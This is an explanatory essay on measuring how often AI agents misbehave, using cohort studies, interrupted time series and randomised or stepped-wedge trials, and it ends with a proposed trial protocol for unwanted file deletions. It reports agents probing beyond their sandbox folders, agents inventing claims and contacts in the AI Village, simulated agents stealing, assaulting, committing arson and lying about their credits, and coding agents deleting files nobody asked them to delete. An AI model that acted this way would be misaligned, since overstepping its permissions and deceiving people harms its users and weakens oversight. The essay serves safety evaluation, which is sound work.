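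Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour shows how optimistic the rule of three can be. With about 700,000 sampled conversations, the rule would give a limit of 0.0004%. They claimed a limit of 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher, because they assumed their search would reliably find a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in the sample at all.

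Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools, with access to the original session and a copy of the code. Another model did no better than guessing when asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones. This is encouraging, but a realistic-looking simulation can still give the wrong failure rate. Predictions are less accurate for outsiders without private logs. Sheahan and Carroll replayed public chats from 2023 and 2024 and predicted real rates to within a factor of about three on average, but errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviour most relevant to agents.

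All of these forecasts assume that future use will resemble past use. This held fairly well over the few months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, when changes in the conversations alone would have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. A new ability could break the assumption immediately. If the next version of the firm's agent is the first that can make payments, none of the saved sessions will contain a payment, and replaying a million of them would give no estimate of how often the agent pays the wrong person.

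## Following a fixed group of agents over time

If the firm's agent becomes able to make payments, the firm can follow the same copies of the agent from the first payment onward. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have followed people this way for decades. The Nurses' Health Study enrolled married nurses aged 30 to 55 in 11 American states in 1976 and sent them a questionnaire every two years. One analysis followed 118,539 of the women, who had no heart disease, stroke or cancer at the start, for eight years and compared strokes among smokers and non-smokers. Researchers could not have run an experiment instead, because they could not make thousands of women smoke.

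Graham Colditz, the first author of that analysis, has now helped adapt the design to AI agents. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) treats each agent as a person and its model as its genes, a trait that stays the same throughout the study and that several agents can share. The number of tasks an agent has completed replaces age, because fast and slow models complete different numbers of tasks in a day. All the agents get the same tasks, but nobody tells them to show the behavior being studied, because an agent told to explore, for example, would show only that it follows instructions.

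### Unneeded files and acts outside the folder

For their first study, Jiang and Colditz enrolled 200 agents built on nine models from five developers. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks on a simulated computer, with a notebook that carried its notes from one task to the next. The instructions listed the files each task needed and said the other files in the folder were not part of it, but didn't forbid opening them. Jiang and Colditz recorded *curiosity* when an agent opened one of those other files, and *probing* when it went beyond its task folder, for example by listing other directories, inspecting the machine's settings or trying something the environment blocked. Both labels describe only the logged actions, not the agents' motives.

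Agents opened unneeded files in 834 of the 3,600 tasks (23%) and probed in 641 (18%). Once an agent had opened an unneeded file in the current task, its odds of later probing were 1.96 times those of an agent that had never opened one. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event, so a 15% chance of probing would rise to about 26%. The estimate adjusts for the model, the task and how many commands the agent had already run. The 95% interval is 1.08 to 3.55, so the link could be very weak or quite strong. If opening unneeded files causes probing, preventing agents from opening them would avoid about a quarter of the probing (interval 5% to 38%).

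The scoring looks reliable. Fixed rules classified every command. A language model scored the tasks separately and agreed with the rules on more than 98% of tasks, as did a person who checked 50 random tasks without seeing the scores. Deciding whether an agent opened a particular file is much easier than deciding whether its user wanted something deleted.

Over the 18 tasks, agents gradually opened unneeded files less often, doing so in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the other twelve. Probing stayed between 17% and 19%. Jiang and Colditz conclude that the risk of probing would not go away by itself. But all agents did the same tasks in the same order, so the effect of time can't be separated from the effect of the tasks. The later folders may have contained less worth opening. Giving each agent the tasks in a different random order would fix this.

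The steady rate of probing is also weaker evidence than it appears. If a quarter of the probing came from opening unneeded files, and that part shrank as agents opened fewer of them, the rate would have fallen only from about 19.5% to 17%. A fall of that size is well within the study's interval for the trend.

### Data checking and wrong answers

The second study followed 106 agents on the same nine models through 20 tasks. Jiang and Colditz recorded whether an agent looked at the data before deciding how to analyse it, for instance by checking that body-mass figures used valid units. Agents checked in 76% of tasks and gave a wrong or missing answer in 30%. Agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks did slightly better on the next one. Their odds of a wrong answer were 18% lower for each standard deviation of extra checking (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.67 to 0.98). Even if checking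 caused the whole difference, raising every agent's rate of checking to that of the top quarter would prevent only about 7% of wrong answers, and the interval for that estimate starts at zero.

When two agents on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Jiang and Colditz take this as a sign that agents with the same "genes" behave differently. It doesn't show that some copies are consistently better than others, because a model's answers vary at random, and a single copy that did a task twice might also get it right once and wrong once. A better test would be whether the copies that made more mistakes early on also made more later.

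### Why the suspected cause has to come first

In a cohort study, *exposure* also means the behaviour that researchers suspect of leading to an outcome. In the first study, the exposure is opening an unneeded file. Researchers have to establish that the exposure came before the outcome, or they may find an effect that doesn't exist.

Suppose agents do 1,000 tasks, and an agent has a 10% chance of probing in each half of a task, whatever else it does. The record of a task ends at the first probe. The agent opens an unneeded file in half of the tasks still running at the midpoint.

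| | Tasks | Tasks with probing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, file opened at some point | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Whole task, file never opened | 550 | 145 | 26% |
| Second half only, file opened at the midpoint | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Second half only, file not opened | 450 | 45 | 10% |

The first comparison makes opening a file appear to reduce probing, although it has no effect. An agent that probed in the first half could not go on to open a file at the midpoint, so all 100 early probes fall in the group that opened no file. Epidemiologists call this *immortal-time bias*, because no one in the exposed group can have had the outcome before the exposure. The second comparison avoids it by counting probes only from the midpoint, when files are opened.

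Classifying agents by later behaviour can also create a false link in the other direction. An agent might find a password while probing in its second task and then start opening every file it sees. If researchers call it a "curious agent" from the first task onwards, its curiosity will look like a cause of the probing rather than an effect. Similarly, if early symptoms lead nurses to give up smoking, quitting can look like a cause of their illness.

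Jiang and Colditz avoid both errors by updating each agent's status with each command. They put an agent that opened unneeded files only in earlier tasks in a separate category, much as a study of smoking would separate former smokers from current ones. The second study likewise uses an agent's checking on past tasks to predict its next answer.

### Does opening files cause probing?

Knowing which behavior came first doesn't rule out confounding. A general tendency to explore may lead some agents to open extra files nearby and later to probe the rest of the machine. In that case, preventing them from opening the files would not stop the probing.

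A small example shows that this could produce the whole result. Suppose explorers do a quarter of the tasks. They open unneeded files in 60% of their tasks and probe in a third, while other agents open unneeded files in 10% and probe in 13%. Within each type of agent, opening unneeded files has no effect on probing. Yet agents overall would probe in 27% of the tasks in which they opened unneeded files and in 16% of the rest, an odds ratio of about 1.95. They would open unneeded files in 23% of all tasks and probe in 18%, which is close to the real rates.

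The data give some indication that agents differed in this way. If every agent had been equally likely to probe, about 194 of the 200 would have done so at least once in 18 tasks. Only 72 ever did, in about nine tasks each. Some of this variation must be due to differences between models, which the analysis adjusts for. But earlier research on agents with memory suggests that two copies of one model can also come to behave differently because of what is in their notebooks. For example, if one copy notes in its second task that a neighbouring directory contains useful instructions, it could look there in every later task.

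Jiang and Colditz acknowledge that unmeasured confounding remains possible. If they release the full logs as planned, researchers could compare each agent only with itself, checking whether it probed more in tasks where it had first opened an unneeded file. This would control for lasting differences between agents, but not for temporary causes, such as a confusing task that makes an agent search everywhere.

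To settle the question, researchers could randomly give half of the agents folders that contain only the files each task needs, and give the other half the original folders. Explorers would then be about equally common in both groups. If opening unneeded files causes a quarter of the probing, agents without those files should probe in about 13% of tasks instead of 18%. If a general tendency causes both behaviours, the two groups should probe at similar rates, or agents without the unneeded files might probe more as they look elsewhere. Removing the files would be better than locking them, because trying to open a locked file could itself count as probing.

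This check would need more agents than the original study. Because about a third of the agents did all the probing, each group would need very roughly 440 agents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would need fewer if they balanced the groups by model.

Jiang and Colditz say their results show "what the design can estimate, not how deployed agents behave". The data are longitudinal, but they aren't field data. No user gave the agents work or interrupted them, no vendor replaced a model halfway through, and none of the 306 agents dropped out.

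### The AI Village

Agents have been followed for longer in two staged settings. The AI Village, run by AI Digest, has given agents computers, internet access and a shared chat since April 2025, and anyone can watch them work. By December, 19 models had pursued 16 goals, such as raising money for charity and selling merchandise, according to *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky). The Village began with four agents working two hours a day. In 2026, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich) described it as having 27 agents working eight hours a day.

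The Village's long record lets readers trace how one event leads to another. During a campaign against poverty, agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. According to Kozobarich, the agents treated the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and saved this in memory for future emails. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Someone who read only the last email would know that the claim was false, but not that it had developed from a rejection.

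The Village is much less suited to measuring trends. Tekofsky finds that agents from late 2025 invented less information and kept to their tasks for longer than those from the spring. But the goal changed every one to four weeks, the number of agents and their hours grew, and the organisers closed the chat to the public partway through one goal. The organisers also told agents not to contact people unasked, after Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them with made-up claims. Any later drop in such emails might be due to that rule.

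Comparing models on the same goal is safer. In a chess tournament, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8. Even then, the Village has only one copy of each model, with one memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept recording software errors in its notes, although many were its own misclicks, and it came to expect more software errors. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have done the same, but a single copy isn't enough to tell.

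The organisers also remove agents that do badly. They retired o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information, including a list of 93 contacts that did not exist, over which the group lost more than eight hours. Removing such an agent makes the remaining group look more truthful even if none of its members has improved. Tekofsky describes the Village as "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment", which seems right.

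### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) had a more controlled design, with five simulated towns of ten agents each, run for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture. Agents needed credits to restore their energy and died if their energy ran out. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but agents had tools for stealing, punching and burning down buildings.

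Emergence AI published the offence totals from its own project in *Emergence World*. The town run by Gemini 3 Flash had 683 offences, the mixed town 352, the Grok 4.1 Fast town 183, the GPT-5-mini town 2 and the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town none.

These totals need to be adjusted for how long the agents lived. All the Grok agents were dead after about four days, so they lived for at most 40 agent-days in total and committed at least 4.6 offences per agent-day. The ten Gemini agents survived all 15 days and also committed 4.6 offences per agent-day. Gemini's total was much higher because its agents lived longer.

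Confidence in the larger difference, between Claude's zero and Gemini's hundreds, depends on how many times each town was run. Akkil and colleagues ran every configuration "several times", without giving the number, and published figures only for one run of each, which they considered representative. They say the broad outcome was the same each time, while the numbers varied. That gives some reason to expect the difference to recur, but readers can't see how much the runs varied.

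The ten agents in a town react to one another, so they count as one case. One run per model can't separate the model's effect from chance, because one of two towns will usually have more offences even if their models are equally prone to them. If equally prone models had three runs each, the chance that all three runs of a given model had more offences than all three of the other would be only 1 in 20. With four runs each, it would be 1 in 70.

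The published offence counts for the mixed town also differ, with 352 in the company's post and 237 in the paper, perhaps because they come from different runs or counting rules. The company says that Claude agents in this town adopted intimidation and theft from their neighbours. In the paper's data, the Claude agents committed three offences in 8,168 actions, all by one agent whose role was to take risks. That is too little evidence to show that their neighbours changed their behaviour.

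Jiang and Colditz's distinction between observed and assigned behaviour also applies to Emergence World. Its standing instructions listed asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", such as punching, as a way for agents to restore their influence, but then described violence as criminal. One role called for physical confrontations. All the towns had the same instructions, so these can't explain the differences between towns, but they make the overall number of offences a poor guide to what agents would do without such prompting.

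The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of credits and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town of an agent begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none, the most in any town. The Grok town had four such cases in far fewer agent-days, so the two rates were similar.

Emergence released a second simulation in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that it had seven worlds, lasted 16 days and included shocks such as phishing attacks. According to a Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация* ("New disturbing simulation"), the world with only Grok agents again ended on the fourth day, after its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. This suggests that the first collapse wasn't due to chance, although the exact day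 may depend mostly on how fast the simulation drains energy. To measure the effect of a phishing attack, researchers would need matching worlds without one, since agents may change over 16 days anyway.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the platform's makers call it the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. The platform may reveal behaviour that short tests miss. But like other constructed tests, it can't show how often deployed agents face the situations its designers built.

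### What a cohort of deployed agents would need

There appears to be no published cohort of agents in ordinary use. To set one up, researchers would first need a *sampling frame*, the list from which they choose agents to enrol. Jiang and Colditz chose models roughly in proportion to each developer's estimated share of use. One of their sources ranks models by requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, so it leaves out firms that buy directly from a developer. Market shares also can't replace a list of agents. The software firm's licences provide such a list, as do a developer's customer accounts, but nobody has a list of all agents.

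A cohort from one firm can still be useful. The nurses were not typical of all American women, but their records helped establish that smoking raises the risk of stroke. The firm could similarly study whether skipping approval leads to deletions.

Researchers would also need consent from the people who use the agents, and probably some protection for others whose emails or files the agents read. Employees may find it hard to refuse their employer, so it would help if somebody outside the firm held the records. Refusals can also bias the results. Suppose 60% of developers agree to take part and their agents make 0.5 unwanted deletions per 1,000 sessions, while the agents of those who refuse make 1.75. The true rate is 1 per 1,000, twice what the study would find. Researchers could check for this bias by asking developers who decline the full study to share just a monthly count of sessions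 and restored files. Developers who know they are being watched may also supervise their agents more closely, at least for the first few weeks.

Studies should enrol agents at first use. If 20 of 100 new agents delete something important in January and their owners abandon them, a study that starts in February will find only the 80 agents with no such deletions. Enrolling at first use also means that every agent starts with an empty memory and no previous deletions. Counting tasks as well as days would help to separate the effects of experience from those of the passage of time, because a heavily used agent may reach its hundredth task months before a lightly used one. Heavily used agents probably get different work, though, so researchers would have to compare similar tasks.

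Unlike a nurse's genes, an agent's model can change during follow-up. A firm that always used the newest Opus model would have switched about every 11 weeks. The study therefore has to treat the model as a variable that can change, and it needs a dated log of every configuration change. The log should also include the reason for each change. If a firm requires approval only for agents that have already deleted something, the agents with approval will be the ones with the worst history, and approval may look harmful even if it prevents further deletions.

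Finally, the study needs rules for agents that leave before it ends. Epidemiologists call such early exits *censoring*, and usually count each participant up to the day they leave. This works if those who leave have the same risk as similar participants who stay, which is unlikely when owners retire agents for causing trouble. Suppose a firm runs 100 equally busy agents, and 10 of them make 10 unwanted deletions per 1,000 sessions while the other 90 make 1. If the firm retires the worst 10, the overall rate falls from 1.9 to 1.0, even though no agent's behavior has changed.

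Researchers should therefore record the date and reason for every retirement, and treat retirement after a failure as a separate outcome. They also need to decide in advance how long an agent can be idle before it counts as having left. Some agents will return with their memories intact, as retired agents in the AI Village can. Researchers should continue the old record for these agents and mark the gap. If the owner has wiped a returning agent's memory, they should enter it as a new agent at its first task, and link to the old record so that a bad history doesn't disappear.

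## Comparing deployed agents through staged releases and randomised trials

Even with complete records, a cohort study can be biased because owners choose when to update their agents. If careful teams wait a month before installing a new version, it will look worse than the old one at first, because mostly careless teams are using it. Researchers can try to correct for this using the timing of releases, or avoid it by randomly assigning who gets which version and when.

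| Design | What researchers compare | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | The rate after a release with the rate that the earlier trend predicts | The trend would have continued without the release |
| Difference-in-differences | The change among early adopters with the change among teams still waiting | Both groups would have changed equally without the release |
| Random assignment of users | Users of the new version with users of the old one on the same dates | Users keep to their version and don't affect one another |
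| Random assignment of organisations or markets | Whole groups on the new version with whole groups on the old one | Groups don't affect one another, and there are enough of them |
| Stepped-wedge rollout | Teams that have switched with teams still waiting, in an order set by lot | Changes over time affect all teams alike |

### A trend with a break

In an *interrupted time series*, researchers measure an outcome at regular intervals, estimate its trend before a known date, and check whether later values depart from that trend. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach when researchers can't randomise. The usual model is

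Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X,

where T is the month, T₀ is the month of the release, and X is 0 before the release and 1 after it. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in slope.

T₀ is easy to forget. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) left it out of their tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, and added it in a *Corrigendum* (2020). Suppose a release in month 12 cuts unwanted deletions by 0.2 per 1,000 sessions at once and by a further 0.02 in each later month. Without T₀, β₂ measures the jump as if it had happened in month 0, which gives −0.2 + 12 × 0.02 = +0.04 and makes the release seem to have raised the rate.

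The tutorial's example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Lopez Bernal and colleagues used 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute coronary events such as heart attacks, with 600 to 1,100 cases a month. After the ban, admissions were about 11% below the expected level, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. The software firm has far less data. It sees about three unwanted deletions a week and changes versions about every 11 weeks, so random variation could easily hide a real change.

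The design also fails if something else that affects the outcome changes at about the same time. Italian hospitals, for example, had been introducing a new blood test for heart damage. This is common with agents because vendors tend to change several things at once. Anthropic released its Sonnet 4.5 model together with version 2.0 of Claude Code in September 2025, so a break in the trend that month could come from either. A new version may also record deletions differently, which would make the recorded rate jump even if the agent behaved the same.

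*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company, used a simple check for such problems. The researchers looked for jumps in developers' output after three model releases and after an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Output was rising throughout the company as people used AI more, so any date in that period would have looked important. The researchers therefore didn't credit the gains to particular models.

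Researchers can improve the design by adding a series that the release shouldn't affect, such as deletions by a different agent at the same firm. They can also withdraw the new version for a few weeks, which is easier to do with software than with a policy such as a smoking ban. If the deletion rate returns to its old level and changes again when the new version comes back, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Agents with memory complicate this test, because notes written under the new version may still influence the old one. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise deciding beforehand whether to expect a jump, a new slope or a delay, since an analyst who tries every shape will probably find one that fits by chance.

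### Early and later adopters

*Difference-in-differences* uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the release. Suppose some teams install a new version in September and others wait until December. Between August and November, unwanted deletions rise from 2.0 to 3.1 per 10,000 sessions among the early adopters and from 2.0 to 2.6 among the later ones. Whatever raised the rate by 0.6 for teams still on the old version, such as harder work in the autumn, presumably affected the early adopters too. The estimated effect of the new version is therefore

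(3.1 − 2.0) − (2.6 − 2.0) = 0.5 per 10,000 sessions.

This calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that the two groups' rates would have risen by the same amount if nobody had installed the new version. The groups had equal rates in August, but their trends may still have differed. Suppose the firm also has figures for May.

| Deletions per 10,000 sessions | May | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
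| Early adopters | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Later adopters | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

From May to August, when every team used the old version, the early adopters' rate had already risen by 1.1 and the later adopters' by 0.6. The difference between the two rises was 0.5 both before and after the release, so the new version probably had no effect. Perhaps the early adopters had been giving their agents harder jobs all year.

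More measurements from before the release can reveal a difference of this kind, but not one that begins on the day of adoption. For example, a team that is about to clear out its old databases might install the new version for that reason.

The analysis also has to follow the same units throughout. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often a person other than the author reviewed code changes at 224 organisations. For one group of contributors, called fleet operators, the review rate was about 50% in early 2024 and later dropped below 30% across all repositories (where projects' code is stored). In a fixed set of active repositories, it dropped only to about 40%. Some of the apparent fall therefore came from a change in which repositories were in the data.

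### 802 developers at one company

He and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to data from a company whose technology chief publicly asked engineers in June 2025 to double their monthly completed code changes within a year, with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The main analysis used the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, of whom 451 had used Cursor or Claude Code and 113 never had.

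Even before adopting AI, the early adopters produced nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues. The design can handle a constant gap like this because it compares changes rather than levels, and He and colleagues found no sign that the groups were diverging before adoption.

By April 2026, the average active developer proposed 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Estimates of how much AI contributed to this rise depend on the method. The simplest model gives a 42% increase from adoption, which falls to 22% after controlling for whatever affected everybody in a given month. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give 18% and 14%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these two estimates are too low because the methods treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general trend over time instead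 of an effect of AI. They may be right, but AI use and output rose together across the company in those months, so its data can't show which explanation is correct. They are more confident that AI raised output than about the size of the effect, and this seems fair. They also treat the gains as an upper bound for the industry, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

The study measures how much people produced, which doesn't show how often the agents made mistakes such as deleting the wrong files. Its closest measure of the agents' conduct is the share of changes that undid earlier ones, which did not rise. That is mildly reassuring about faulty code, but it wouldn't reveal a deleted folder that a developer quietly restored.

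### Keeping an old version running

A vendor could keep early adopters from skewing the comparison by assigning versions to users at random. It might give a new version to 90% of users and keep the other 10% on the old one for a few months. Both groups would work during the same weeks, and any differences between them in eagerness, skill or type of work would be due to chance. Because of the age-period-cohort problem, such a trial can't separate the effects of a version's design from those of its age, but a customer choosing between two versions today doesn't need to separate them.

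Researchers should count users under the version they were randomly assigned, even if some switch. Suppose the old version makes 1 unwanted deletion per 1,000 sessions and the new one makes 2. If 20% of the people assigned to the old version install the new one, the old group's rate rises to 1.2, and the new version's rate looks 1.67 times as high instead of twice as high. This estimate is too low, but leaving out the switchers could distort the comparison more, since they may be the heaviest users with the riskiest work.

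### Developers who refused to work without AI

Random assignment depends on people accepting the group they are assigned to. METR's trials with software developers show how people can become less willing to accept this as a technology becomes popular.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers for the earlier trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each one. Fixing the tasks beforehand was a good precaution because people using AI may write longer code or split one job into several, which raises a count of code changes even if no more work gets done. The researchers checked 54 screen recordings to see whether the programmers followed the rules and found three breaches.

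Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. The result is now historical, since it covers the tools of February to June 2025, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal, because more developers had declined to take part rather than do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

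For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on five of them and 80% on the other five, so the average saving is 45%. If she submits only the first five, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. The coin flip is still fair for every task in the trial, but the trial leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most.

METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low. Other problems could add to the error. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and if people generally abandon the hardest of those tasks, the remaining ones will make working without AI look quicker than it is. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people too,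 and it is hard to separate the selection due to pay from the selection due to the tools.

METR is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive trials, and tasks that the researchers choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

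Like He and colleagues, METR measured people's output. A trial of agents' conduct can avoid the worst of METR's difficulties by comparing two versions of an agent, because nobody has to work without AI. Some users may still refuse the old version if it is much less capable, so the comparison works best with versions released a few months apart.

### When one user's agent affects another's

A trial can also give the wrong answer even when everybody follows the rules. If agents on the new version affect people still using the old one, which is called *spillover*, those people no longer show what would have happened without the new version.

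Spillover happens partly through code review. At He and colleagues' company, proposed changes grew to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. This could have left developers who never used AI with less time for their own code, and comparing AI users with them would then exaggerate AI's benefit. When He and colleagues left these developers out, their largest estimate changed little, from 42% to 45%. This doesn't rule out spillover, though, because people who had not yet adopted AI also reviewed code.

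Code from agents may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion.

A few agents may be enough to affect a whole group. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small share of randomly behaving bots made people significantly better at coordinating with one another. The experiment is evidence that such effects exist, but its bots were much simpler than today's agents, whose effects could be larger or smaller.

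In a market, spillover can produce an effect that disappears once everybody has the new version. Suppose 200 shopping agents compete for 100 cheap tickets. A random half get a faster version, and they win 70 of the tickets. In the trial, the new version succeeds for 70% of its users and the old one for 30%. But if all 200 agents get the faster version, still only 100 can win a ticket.

Researchers can solve this problem by randomising whole markets, so that either every agent in a market gets the new version or none does. Half of the agents win a ticket in both kinds of market, so the trial correctly finds no overall benefit. The randomised group should be large enough to contain most of the spillover. For coding agents, this might be a team that shares folders, or a whole organisation if its teams often work on one another's code.

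Randomising teams instead of individual sessions requires a much larger sample. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 deletions per 1,000 sessions, researchers need about 25,000 independent sessions on each version. If each team contributes 1,000 sessions, and two sessions from the same team have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 11, so researchers need 275,000 sessions on each version, or 275 teams.

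When a trial randomises whole markets, the main limit is the number of markets. If three of six markets get the new version and the two versions are equally good, there is still a 1 in 10 chance that those three will all do better, or all do worse, than the other three. With eight markets split evenly, the chance is 1 in 35.

If there are enough teams, researchers can also estimate the spillover by giving the new version to everybody in some teams, half the people in others and nobody in the rest. The estimate would be any difference between old-version users in the mixed teams and those in teams without the new version.

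### Drawing lots for the order

In a *stepped-wedge* rollout, every team eventually gets the new version, and a lottery decides the order. At each stage, researchers compare the teams that have switched with those still waiting, and each team with its own past. This design suits vendors that already release new versions gradually, and fewer customers should refuse to take part, because they only have to wait for the new version.

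The main difficulty is that most early sessions use the old version and most late ones use the new version. If developers' work gets harder during the trial, a simple average will make the new version look worse. The analysis therefore has to compare teams within the same weeks. The effect may also change after a team switches, for example as the agent's memory fills up, so a single average can hide a problem that takes two months to develop. Teams that know their switch date may save up risky jobs for the new version, which would raise its deletion rate even if both versions were equally likely to delete something on the same job.

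### A protocol for unwanted deletions

The following trial would test whether a new version of a coding agent makes unwanted deletions more or less often than the previous one. It would release the new version in a random order and keep one group on the old version until the end. The proposed sizes are based on the software firm's figures.

A hundred teams of about eight developers, from several firms, take part for ten weeks. The team is the unit of randomisation because its members share folders. After all the teams have enrolled, an outside custodian randomly divides those within each firm into five groups. Each team learns its date two days in advance, so it has little time to save up risky jobs.

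| Group of 20 teams | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Weeks 5–6 | Weeks 7–8 | Weeks 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | New | New | New | New |
| B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |
| E | Old | Old | Old | Old | Old |

The old version is the frozen reference. The vendor keeps the model, instructions, tools and default permissions of both the old and new versions unchanged for ten weeks, except for urgent security fixes, which it applies to both on the same day. Every week, the custodian runs the same probes on each version to check that neither has changed.

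An unwanted deletion occurs when the agent removes or overwrites a file that existed before the session, and neither the user's request nor an approved step covered that file. Software on the firms' machines records every removal the same way for both versions, so the count doesn't depend on complaints. The software flags removals of files that no request or approval named. Two reviewers who don't know which version the agent was then decide whether the request covered the file, and a third settles disagreements. A session with several unwanted deletions counts only once.

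Exposure is the number of sessions in which the agent had permission to delete files. A session starts with a developer's request and ends when the agent finishes or the developer moves on to another job. Developers might split their work into more sessions with the new version, so the trial also reports deletions per developer per week.

At the firm's pace of 80 sessions per developer a month, the trial would record about 147,000 sessions, 40% of them on the new version. If sessions were independent, this would be about three times the data needed to detect a doubling in deletions from 1 to 2 per 1,000 sessions. The extra data has to offset the precision lost to correlation within teams and to comparing versions within weeks, so the custodian should simulate the trial on older logs before it starts. The trial would probably not detect a 50% rise in deletions.

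The labels need an audit, because reviewers can misjudge what a user wanted. For a random sample of 100 flagged cases, the custodian asks the developer whether the file was meant to be deleted. Missed deletions are harder to find. Even if reviewers read 2,000 unflagged sessions and found none, the software could still be missing 1.5 per 1,000 sessions, which is more than the rate under study. A better check would be to stage 200 unwanted deletions with each version, in copies of real folders, and count how many the software flags.

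The custodian publishes the analysis plan before the first team switches. For each team and two-week period, the main model is

ln(expected deletions) = ln(sessions) + team + period + θ × N,

where N is 1 if the lottery had assigned the team to the new version by then and 0 otherwise. The team term allows for lasting differences between teams, and the period term for anything that affects all of them at once. The result is e^θ, the rate on the new version divided by the rate on the old one. Its interval has to allow for correlation within teams. The plan also covers teams that withdraw, and a check like He and colleagues' invented release, in which the analyst pretends that groups B, C and D switched two weeks early and uses only data from the old version. This check should find no effect.

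The stopping rule covers harm from either version. If an agent destroys data that nobody can restore, the custodian pauses that version while outside experts investigate. The custodian also compares the two rates after weeks 4, 6 and 8, and moves every team to the safer version if the difference is so large that it would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. With three comparisons, the risk of stopping because of a chance difference is at most 0.3%.

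The custodian could be a university or an audit body, as long as its fee doesn't depend on the result. It holds the lottery list and the logs, and the vendor sees no results before the trial ends, except when an agent has caused serious harm.

The trial would estimate the difference between versions better than the absolute rate, because volunteers may be unusual and may behave differently when researchers are logging them, as Mitchell and colleagues warn about chatbot trials.

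### Cost, secrecy and the people who have to wait

The trial would take less extra work than its size suggests, because the developers would have run most of these sessions anyway. If the software flagged 1,000 sessions and two reviewers each spent five minutes on every one, the review would take about 170 hours in total. The burden on the vendor may be more serious, since it has to keep an old version running and leave two versions unchanged for ten weeks. A small vendor might not be able to do that, and could test the versions on saved jobs instead.

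Secrecy is harder to deal with, as a recent outside review of Anthropic showed. METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how fast its models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make it "harder for others to check METR's work", but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster.

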